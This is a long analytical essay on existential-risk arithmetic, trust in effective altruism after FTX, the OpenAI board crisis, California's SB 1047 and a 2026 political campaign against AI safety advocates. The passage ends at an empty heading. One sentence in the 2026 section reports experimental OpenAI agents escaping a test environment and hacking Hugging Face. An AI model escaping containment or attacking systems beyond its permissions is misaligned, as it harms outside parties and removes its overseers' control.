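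Many people who worry about existential risk believe it is far higher. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) mentions estimates of 1 in 6 for this century and, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, nearly 1 in 5. Thorstad argues that such pessimism can make reducing the risk less valuable, contrary to what people often assume, because humanity may survive one danger only to die of the next.

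Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. If humanity gets through this one, it can expect to have 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5 centuries, counting the present one. Removing this century's risk entirely is therefore worth:

0.2 × 5 = 1 century

If the risk is 50% in every century, survivors can expect only two centuries, and removing this century's risk is worth 0.5 × 2, which is again one century. A higher risk means there is more to prevent now, but it also shortens the future that prevention would save, so the two effects cancel. The table applies this to Bostrom's calculation.

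| After this century | Expected lives if humanity survives it | Lives gained by cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity certainly lasts a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100 million |
| The risk stays at 20% per century | 5 billion | 50 |
| The risk falls to one in a million per century | about 10¹⁵ | about 10 million |

The last row describes what philosophers call a time of perils, in which the danger is high now but will soon become very low and stay there. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a pessimist about present risk needs this hypothesis to claim that reducing that risk has astronomical value. He also concludes that arguments for the hypothesis are too weak unless they appeal to AI. Some people expect a well-controlled superintelligence to protect humanity from other dangers. The longtermist argument for AI safety then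 depends on a forecast of what AI will do long after people have made it safe.

Defenders of longtermism reply that Thorstad is too confident. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on an effective altruist forum, quotes Beckstead's view that giving humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving for a billion years would be overconfident. The post adds that even a constant risk might be much lower than the 0.1% a year that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed. Yew-Kwang Ng, another economist, thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Humanity can expect 1,000 more years at Stern's level of risk and 10,000 at a tenth of it. If the two estimates are equally credible, the average is 5,500 years, most of which comes from the more hopeful one.

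The same reasoning applies to the table. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance of a time of perils should still value Bostrom's small cut in risk at about 100,000 lives, not 50. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) also disputes Thorstad's conclusion in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, but calls Thorstad's objections "consistently thoughtful and interesting".

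The replies show that Thorstad hasn't proved the value is small, but they make that value depend mainly on hopeful possibilities that people may think unlikely. The less likely those possibilities are, the closer the argument comes to fanaticism. None of this affects the estimate of 8 million living people, which doesn't assume that anyone survives beyond the present century.

### Gambling with other people's lives

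Side constraints apply to advocates as well as to exchanges. Someone who believes 8 million lives depend on a new law may be tempted to exaggerate a forecast to get it passed. Chappell would warn that people will stop believing the next forecast. A believer in side constraints would say that the legislators are entitled to the truth even if they never discover the lie. Neither objects to ordinary safety research, which doesn't take anything from anyone.

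Advocates can also use the comparison with FTX to criticize the companies that build advanced AI. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and carries on is accepting 400 million deaths in expectation in the hope of a much better world. This is Cowen's game with better odds, and a risk-neutral developer should play if success would make the world more than about 5% better than it is now. A decision rule that squares the probabilities raises that threshold only to about 11%, so people who disagree about the right rule could easily agree to go ahead.

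The objection from side constraints is much stronger against AI development than against FTX. FTX's customers at least chose to open accounts, but nobody has asked the world's 8 billion people whether they want to take part in the gamble on AI. The 2023 open letter made a similar point when it said that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions.

Developers can correctly reply that everyone imposes some risk on strangers without asking, for example by driving. But a 5% chance of death is 50,000 times the risk that leads cyclists to wear helmets. Developers can also point out that the people at risk would benefit from new medicines and greater wealth. FTX's customers might have benefited from Alameda's investments too, but they had not given Bankman-Fried permission to make that choice for them.

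A third defence is that somebody less careful will build the technology anyway. MacAskill once defended bankers who earn to give in the same way, but he gave up that argument. It is no stronger for AI companies, because a new company may make the others hurry. The defence could still be right for a company that makes the industry safer, but every company has an interest in believing that it does.

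A developer who thinks the danger is negligible can deny knowingly gambling with people's lives. That denial is harder for developers who warn the public about extinction while building the systems they fear. But if the danger is real, the developer who dismissed it puts people at just as much risk.

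## Trust in AI safety advocacy, 2023–2025

Hardly anyone can check for themselves whether AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, so voters and legislators have to decide how far to trust the people who say it does. In November 2022, some of those people learned that their funding had come from a fraudster. Surveys show that effective altruists then lost some trust in their leaders, while the general public barely noticed. Nobody seems to have surveyed legislators or technology executives in the same way, so the evidence about them comes mostly from what they and journalists wrote.

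### Effective altruists

The 2022 EA Survey, a questionnaire for members of the effective altruism movement, was already open when FTX failed. In December, Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism added questions about the collapse, which 1,312 people answered. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that respondents rated their satisfaction with the community 0.54 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being at the start of November. Among the 951 who gave both ratings, 43% were less satisfied in December, 53% were equally satisfied and 4% were more satisfied.

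People may misremember how satisfied they used to be, and a comparison that doesn't depend on memory shows a smaller drop. *EA Survey 2022* reports average satisfaction of 7.26 in 2020 and 6.95 among people who answered after the collapse, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. But the two groups weren't made up of all the same people, and anyone who had left in disgust was unlikely to respond.

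| December 2022 statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| FTX gave me concerns about the movement's central organisations | 58% |
| FTX gave me concerns about the community and its norms | 55% |
| FTX gave me concerns about the leaders of those organisations | 48% |
| I am less likely to associate myself with effective altruism publicly | 38% |
| I have substantially lost trust in public figures or leaders | 31% |
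| FTX gave me concerns about effective altruist principles or philosophy | 25% |

Two-thirds of respondents said the crisis had not given them concerns about the principles. So, like MacAskill, most distinguished between a man who had behaved badly and ideas that were still sound. Respondents who prioritised longtermist causes, including AI risk, were less concerned than others on every question and less likely to want the community to look very different. Critics could call that complacency, but it could also be a fair judgement, since FTX is weak evidence against longtermism in particular.

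The survey closed on 1 January 2023, two months before Time reported that leaders had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried, so it can't show how members reacted to that report. A smaller follow-up survey of 398 people ran from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024. Average satisfaction was 6.77, about 0.2 points lower than a year earlier. Trust in the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy had also fallen, though most respondents still trusted both. About 46% wanted the community to change more in response to FTX than it already had, and 26% disagreed.

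By then FTX was one grievance among many. Of the 304 people who explained their dissatisfaction, 22% named the choice of causes as a very important reason, 20% named leadership, 19% named problems of diversity and inclusion, and 13% named FTX. About 16% thought the movement paid too much attention to AI, extinction or the far future, a complaint that is hard to attribute to Bankman-Fried.

### The public

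Few Americans had an opinion of effective altruism that the FTX collapse could change. In the autumn of 2023 the polling firm YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with it, but *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* gives good reasons to doubt that figure. People often claim to recognise a phrase because they know the words in it. In a later survey by Rethink Priorities, 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Rethink Priorities therefore asks people who claim to know about effective altruism to explain what it is.

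| Survey of US adults | Claimed to have heard of effective altruism | Estimated to have really heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 1–3% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% |

The first of these surveys, described in Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, had 6,130 participants and took place seven months before the collapse. The last had about 5,600. The table rules out any large rise in awareness after the scandal, but it isn't good evidence of a decline because the checks varied. YouGov found that 81% of people who said they knew of effective altruism approved of it. Most of them probably didn't know of it, so that figure mainly reflects a favorable reaction to the name.

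Many more people had heard of FTX. In early 2025, 16% of adults said they knew of the company and 20% of Bankman-Fried, both slightly fewer than the previous summer. Most didn't associate either with effective altruism. Of 233 university students surveyed between November 2022 and February 2023 who had encountered effective altruism, only 13 mentioned FTX or its founder. In surveys of the general public, about 1% of the people who knew of the movement mentioned FTX. But the students were asked what effective altruism was and where they had heard of it, so some may have thought worse of it because of FTX without saying so.

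In the 2025 survey, people who had heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who hadn't. This comparison covers only the roughly 1% of respondents who could clearly explain effective altruism, a few dozen people. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since people who follow technology news closely enough to know about FTX have probably read other criticism of the movement too.

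Meanwhile, Americans were becoming more worried about AI. The Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In December 2022, the month after FTX failed, 38% were more concerned than excited. By August 2023 the figure was 52%, and it stayed at about half in 2024 and 2025. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they made development slower.

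These polls don't show that the public trusted AI safety advocates. People worried about AI may be thinking of their jobs or faked videos, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. But support for regulation didn't depend on the reputation of a movement that only 1–2% of adults could describe.

### Governments pay attention

AI safety gained more official attention in 2023 than in any earlier year. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of researchers.

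President Biden issued his executive order on AI on 30 October. On 1 and 2 November the British government held its summit on extreme risks at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for catastrophic harm. The New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on the second day of the summit. Britain and the United States both set up institutes to test advanced models.

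Some of the people advising those governments had close links to effective altruism. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action expected from the White House the following week. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports his claim and adds that others have called him a luminary of the movement. He had an interest in making RAND sound influential, but his claim still suggests that the FTX collapse had not shut such people out.

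Advocates might still have achieved more without the scandal. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and governments would have given AI far more attention in 2023 even if the exchange had survived. Some effective altruists heard that the scandal had unusually alarmed people working in policy, which is plausible, but nobody measured this.

### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 the journalist Brendan Bordelon began a series in Politico on the influence of effective altruists and AI safety groups (*Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*). Lazzaro (2023) summarised his first report, on congressional staff, in the Fortune article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, who led the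 Senate's inquiry into AI regulation, relied on three other senators for AI legislation, each of whom had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work in government, so the arrangement was legal. Critics still saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to companies that Congress might regulate. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Critics also feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now.

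Crary and Cremer had made the same complaint about rich donors, and it doesn't depend on fraud. Lazzaro sets out the whole case without mentioning FTX or Bankman-Fried, comparing the fellowships instead with corporate lobbying, on which Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million in 2022. FTX's collapse probably made the complaint more convincing indirectly. After the Future Fund closed, Open Philanthropy paid for so much of the remaining AI safety work that a reporter could trace a large part of the field to one couple's fortune.

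The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran the fellowships, later told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work. By 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. But Horizon's money came largely from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Open Philanthropy, and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave it an initial $2.9 million, and the couple's foundation gave another $11.8 million in 2023. Even without instructing fellows, a funder can influence policy by helping choose which subjects Congress has experts on.

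The suspicion that the fellows served the AI industry has less support. Two of the fellows Horizon profiled had worked on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to make chipmakers serve American customers first. Such rules cost Nvidia money, so they would be an odd goal for someone secretly working for the industry, though AI developers that compete with Chinese companies may gain from them. Banks's office didn't say whether the fellow had helped write the bill.

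Not all effective altruists dismissed the criticism. In the forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one commenter thought the movement should discuss whether its funders' strategy of working inside AI companies creates problems. The commenter cited the activist Holly Elmore, who had written that many effective altruist institutions wouldn't fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development because they feared losing influence.

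### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after Bankman-Fried's conviction, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to humanity rather than to investors. Its members said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days.

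Reporters immediately compared the crisis at OpenAI with FTX. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, opened by noting that both companies had a founder named Sam and had blown up in November. He acknowledged that the two men were wildly different, but said effective altruism linked their companies. He also quoted Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, who said that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is an insult for someone who wants to slow technology down.) Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) called the events effective altruism's second major crisis in a year. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* said the movement's reputation had already "cratered" along with Bankman-Fried's fortunes.

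The OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman did have links to effective altruism, but some reporters exaggerated them. Two of the four directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had held positions in effective altruist organisations. Semafor counted a third, Adam D'Angelo, mainly because he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* points out that nobody had ever mentioned D'Angelo on the Effective Altruism Forum, and that the fourth director, Ilya Sutskever, merely shared a worry about AI that Alan Turing had also expressed. Semafor had compared OpenAI's directors with Bankman-Fried without disclosing that he had once been its largest outside investor, providing $10 million of the $25 million it raised before its launch.

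The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman was in some ways the reverse of what happened at FTX. Unlike Alameda's senior staff, who could not remove a founder they distrusted, OpenAI's directors had the power to remove their chief executive. After FTX, critics had told effective altruists to build institutions that could restrain a powerful founder, and OpenAI's board was supposed to be one. It failed because the directors barely explained their decision and because employees and investors had a large financial stake in Altman staying. A planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at $86 billion.

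A law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal reported in March 2024 that it had resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. By then the story of an effective altruist coup was well established. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* reports that some effective altruists thought the struggle might hurt their reputation as badly as FTX had. It did less damage among the movement's own members, who cited FTX as a very important reason for dissatisfaction about three times as often as OpenAI in a survey that opened three weeks after Altman's return. Technology executives may well have ranked OpenAI above FTX. FTX had cost some of them an investment, but OpenAI's board had shown that a worry about AI could threaten a company they all depended on.

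Tallinn, who had invested in AI companies, told Semafor that the crisis showed how fragile this kind of voluntary governance is, and that the world shouldn't rely on it. If he is right, the case for legal rules is stronger.

### Accelerationists

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. Their quarrel with effective altruism began before FTX failed. In *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a conversation transcribed on diyhpl.us, a co-founder using the name Beff Jezos recalled that effective altruism had been a popular movement and "we decided to troll them a bit." Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists AI safety and effective altruism among the accelerationists' chief adversaries. It names Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, among the prominent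 people who took an interest in the movement.

The collapse gave accelerationists and their sympathisers an easy way to discredit AI safety advocates and effective altruists as a group. After the OpenAI crisis, Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* described a bizarre class of "safetyists", "decels", "doomers" and effective altruists who shared relationships and philosophical foundations, then named Bankman-Fried as a well-known adherent. Even a neutral explanation could have this effect. Mother Jones introduced accelerationism as a repudiation of the movement that the disgraced cryptocurrency mogul had backed, which made the accelerationists sound as if they had been right about him.

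The accelerationists had not objected to Bankman-Fried's reasoning about risk, though. Verdon complained that giving to charity is a waste because a charity doesn't grow as a company does. In a manifesto published in October 2023, Andreessen argued that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. His argument weighs present restrictions against huge benefits to people whom a future technology might help. Torres had attacked longtermism for reasoning with this structure, and Andreessen's version needs the same unproven estimates. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* argues similarly that followers of either effective altruism or effective accelerationism can justify almost any course of action. Andreessen's list of enemy ideas included both "existential risk" and "tech ethics", so he saw less difference than Gebru did between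 AI ethics, her own field, and AI safety, which she criticised.

### California's SB 1047

People invoked FTX most directly against legislation in 2024, during the debate over California's SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to test whether it could help cause a disaster, such as a mass-casualty attack, and to take precautions. The state could have sued developers whose models caused such harm. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

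The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, so opponents pointed to the centre's funders. When someone posted a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism, Tan replied "EA just doing EA things" (Fortune, 2024). The newsletter From the New World, whose author ran a group that opposed the bill, linked the centre to Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Tallinn. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* named the same three men as backers of the AI safety movement as a whole.

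The claim that the centre had taken FTX's money was true, but it doesn't show that the bill was bad. Other objections would have applied whoever had written it. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* argued that if developers are liable for crimes that other people commit with their models, they will stop releasing powerful models for anyone to download and modify. That is a serious drawback that any legislator would have had to consider.

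The large companies mostly made practical arguments. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024) describes long letters to lawmakers from Meta, Microsoft and Google. Opponents said compliance costs could cripple start-ups and hurt the state's economy. The companies said little about the protections for whistleblowers.

Some opponents claimed that the bill was a trick by the big AI companies to keep smaller rivals out. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, written by a supporter of the bill, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it, as did Anthropic after legislators adopted some of its suggestions. Politico's sources had worried that effective altruists would shield AI companies from regulation. A year later, the companies' allies were accusing effective altruists of regulating them out of business. Both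 accusations could be partly true, since the movement includes people who work for Anthropic and people who want to shut such companies down, but neither is based on anything Bankman-Fried did.

Supporters tried to avoid the argument about extinction. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the centre's lobbying arm, told KQED that people didn't have to find it plausible that an AI would wake up and kill everyone to support the bill, because hackers using AI to take down a power grid would be bad enough. Supporters also cited polls in which the public backed the bill. Martin Casado of Andreessen's investment firm replied that there was a massive outcry against it, and Semafor's *The brewing storm over California’s AI bill* notes that he linked to prominent opponents. A list of prominent opponents isn't evidence of what voters think, although polls by advocacy groups can also steer respondents towards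 an answer.

Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a company was using a model where mistakes are dangerous. He didn't mention effective altruism or FTX. Industry pressure and opposition from well-known Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi are more likely causes of the veto than a scandal almost two years old. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but leaves out most of what the companies had fought hardest against.

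### Avoiding the name

In the late 2023 follow-up survey, 31% of respondents said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Another 15% had temporarily stopped promoting effective altruism, but only 6% had stopped permanently. Many people evidently thought the name, but not the work, had become a liability.

Anthropic's founders had more reason than most to avoid the effective altruism label, since Bankman-Fried had been one of the company's largest investors. Daniela Amodei told WIRED in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it was rather outdated. The Standard reports that her brother Dario, the chief executive, says he isn't part of the movement. But both have close ties to it. Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, was once Dario's roommate and now works at Anthropic. Transformer reports that Dario has signed the Giving What We Can pledge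 and that another co-founder published a post in 2019 explaining why he identified as an effective altruist. It also reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruist conference in San Francisco in early 2026.

Someone can share a movement's concerns and give away a tenth of their income without joining it, so the Amodeis may be describing themselves accurately. But such statements look bad to people who are already suspicious. In September 2023, OpenAI told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists. Two months later its board dismissed Altman, and reporters quoted the denial alongside details of Toner's and McCauley's careers. OpenAI would have been less embarrassed if it had been open about the directors' ties to the movement.

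Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It said it was working with more donors and wanted to distinguish itself from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. It had raised more than $300 million from other donors for global health and wellbeing in the previous few years, and it now runs funds for causes such as AI safety and animal welfare, open to anyone giving at least $250,000 a year. Neither reason for the new name concerned FTX, and the old name hadn't mentioned effective altruism. If the plan works, AI safety groups will depend less on one couple's fortune, which would answer a complaint critics made both before and after FTX collapsed. But much of the new money may come from Anthropic's employees, in which case the people judging whether AI companies are safe will depend on those companies' shareholders.

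## The 2026 political campaign against effective altruism

By September 2026 the dispute over who pays for AI safety had reached the White House. In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The pseudonymous right-wing writer DataRepublican reported in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* that his post drew more than 170 million views. Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies and the US government to limit the pace of development together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk broadly agreed with him. President Trump called the fears about AI a hoax,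 and his officials and allies blamed effective altruism for them.

### The administration and its allies

In mid-September the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

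The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which in February had refused to lift its limits on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that work without human intervention. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, according to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. This complaint is about who decides how the military uses a company's product, and it doesn't depend on whether moral calculations should count future people.

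David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, said that organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. He also told Amodei to stop pretending that his reasons for slowing down were purely altruistic, because AI companies could face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He may be right about that incentive, but a company that fears such lawsuits is worried about something that could happen soon, which fits badly with the charge that Amodei is a fanatic who puts distant generations first.

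Sacks also has a financial interest in AI. When he joined the administration, his venture firm had to sell some of its AI holdings but kept others, and some officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* describes this and a wider split among Trump's aides. In May, Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap an order that would have subjected AI models to a long government review. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared AI-led attacks on banks, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then persuaded Trump to sign a scaled-back version. Some people inside the White House therefore shared some of the worries about AI that their colleagues attributed to a cult.

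Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir and an ally of Trump, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, Yáñez-Richards reported for the news agency EFE. He said that Communist vanguards claimed special knowledge of the inevitable course of history, and that the new vanguard claims to know humanity's probable course. In his view, both conclude that a few enlightened people must restrict everyone else for their own good.

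Sankar's comparison resembles Cremer and Kemp's 2021 criticism of existential risk research, that a small and unrepresentative group was deciding which dangers mattered. They wanted democratic checks on that group. Amodei was asking for government involvement, which voters can at least influence. Leaving the pace of development to the companies gives the decision to an even smaller group. Sankar's argument is stronger against advocates who ask the public to accept their probabilities on trust.

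### The White House memo

During the week of 21 September, a memo attacking effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. An outside political adviser to Trump wrote it. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes the memo, based on a copy Axios obtained. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser also claimed that the movement values possible machine minds above Americans.

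The adviser named Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who had built the movement's network and called their connections "the Anthropic knot". The memo also covers abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, but the adviser didn't directly tie these subjects to Amodei. Sources told Axios that Trump's surrogates considered Amodei an easy target because of his politics and his focus on AI safety.

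Bankman-Fried also appears in the memo. Curi and Caputo report that the adviser "makes sure to mention him" without linking him to abortion, veganism or the other subjects on that list. Mentioning him associates those charges with his disgrace but does not support them.

### The New York Post and METR

Earlier, in May 2026, the New York Post's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* accused the movement of having "embedded" more than 80 journalists in mainstream newsrooms. Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who had disputed Thorstad's conclusions, replied in *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece* that some journalists are also vegetarians, Mormons or Sikhs, and nobody is alarmed by this. Journalists who write about a movement should disclose that they belong to it, but the number who belong doesn't show that anyone's reporting was wrong.

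In September the newspaper criticized METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems. Amodei had proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators from groups such as METR nearly the same access as employees. Arvinte (2026), in *„Altruismul Eficient”, ideologia „Woke” și schemele șefilor AI*, retells the Post's case that METR was too close to Anthropic to judge it. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had been Amodei's flatmate and his colleague at OpenAI, and was later one of the first trustees of a trust that helps govern Anthropic. METR and its affiliates had also received money from Moskovitz and Tallinn, who both invested in Anthropic.

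METR answered that it takes no money from AI companies or their staff, that its donors have no say in its projects and that employees must disclose conflicts of interest. Perry Metzger, who chairs a policy group called Alliance for the Future, wasn't satisfied and asked how regulators would treat a big bank whose auditors were all former employees, paid by the bank's own investors. The comparison is exaggerated, since METR's staff aren't all former Anthropic employees, but the concern is reasonable because even an honest evaluator can go easy on old friends. A government could address it by adding evaluators with no such ties or employing its own.

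According to Arvinte, the Post's article describes Bankman-Fried as a former adherent of effective altruism and one of Anthropic's biggest early investors. This is little evidence about METR, because the FTX estate sold his stake in 2024 and the conflicts of interest that matter come from donors and friends who are still active.

### Citizens before foreigners

The right's complaint about future people predates September. In February 2026, a writer for the British magazine Spiked complained in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* that effective altruists "downgraded and ignored" the needs of people alive today. Torres and Crary had been making much the same objection for years, but about different people. Torres's main example in 2021 was Bangladeshis whom rising seas might drive from their homes. In the White House memo, the neglected people are American citizens and families,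 and one of the charges is that effective altruists care too much about foreigners.

Critics on the right can't consistently argue both that effective altruism should help living people everywhere and that it should favour Americans. DataRepublican objects that effective altruists might spend a billion dollars on a future AI catastrophe instead of protecting children from malaria. But nearly all of those children live outside the United States, so if the movement bought more bednets, it would face the charge of putting foreigners over citizens.

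William Thibeau, who works at the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, gives the fullest defence of favouring one's own people in *Misanthropic Altruism*, published in Compact. He starts from the fact that your daughter's smile is dearer to you than a stranger's. He says effective altruists treat this preference as an evolutionary defect and give every sentient being in every place and time the same claim on us. He cites the longtermist figure of more than 10⁵⁸ potential future beings, human and digital, and predicts that the movement's utopia would dissolve America "in the name of humanity".

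Many moral philosophers agree that parents may put their children first. Someone can accept this and still donate to strangers, and even people who keep the Giving What We Can pledge can spend nine-tenths of their income on family and everything else. Thibeau's argument is stronger when applied to governments, because citizens pay taxes and obey laws partly in return for protection. But it doesn't show that a government should ignore AI risk. If there really is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone, his reader's daughter is in as much danger as the stranger, so even a father who cares only about her has reason to want the risk reduced.

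The memo's line about shrimp has some basis. Rethink Priorities has tried to compare how much different animals can suffer or feel pleasure, and DataRepublican converts its estimates into 32 shrimps or three chickens to one human. DataRepublican acknowledges that the researchers say they aren't establishing absolute ratios of worth. People can reject such comparisons without changing their view of AI, since the estimate that a research programme might save 8 million living people doesn't use them.

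### Opposite aims

AI ethics researchers who complain that talk of extinction crowds out present harms usually want more regulation of the systems already in use. Genevieve Smith gives examples of these harms in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (2026). In one study, researchers examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. It predicted how much a patient would cost, not how ill they were. Because the health system spends less on Black patients, the algorithm rated them as needing less care than equally sick white patients. Correcting this would have nearly tripled the share of Black patients who received extra help.

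Smith wants companies to audit their systems for such patterns and to be open about how they work. She supports Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The policy framework that the Trump administration sent to Congress in March would override state laws of this kind. It covers some present harms, including dangers to children and the effects of AI infrastructure on communities, but leaves out discrimination, transparency and environmental damage. Sacks, one of its main architects, had called state laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling".

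The same officials oppose both the people who fear extinction and those who say this fear distracts from discrimination. They make one of the same criticisms as Gebru, but she can't expect their help with her cause. Even if the campaign discredited AI safety, that wouldn't require hospitals to audit their software.

Thibeau, the Compact contributor, wants Congress to make AI companies disclose the instructions and values they train into their models, reveal the networks of grants that fund laboratories important to national security, and let the government audit what it buys. Smith could support some of that disclosure. But Thibeau also wants companies to certify that their systems will carry out lawful orders without an engineer's veto, which sounds like a response to Anthropic's refusal in February. Unlike Smith's rules, which would protect people from companies and public bodies that use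 AI badly, his would make AI more obedient to the government.

On the left, The New Republic again criticised the movement, without siding with Trump, for ranking charities by their results. A programme that helps former prisoners into work might cost $10,000 a week. If a bednet costs $2 to $5 and every 600 nets save a child, the same money could save three to eight children. A strict effective altruist could then regard the programme as harmful, because it uses money that would have saved lives.

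Everyone in this example is alive today, so the objection does not concern longtermism. It also resembles the memo more than the writer probably intended, since the former prisoners are Americans and most of the children would be African. The reasons for objecting differ, though. The memo's author thinks Americans should come first, while the writer in The New Republic doubts that anyone can objectively weigh one group's good against another's and fears that rich people will choose weights that suit them.

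Another writer on the left was more worried that people who rejected these ideas would also dismiss the risks of AI. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, he called the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (ERL) a mix of the absurd and the nonsensical, and said it gave him pause that so many people who predict doom believe them. But he wrote that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine". Few people on either side of the September dispute made that distinction so clearly.

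### Singer and Robinson reply

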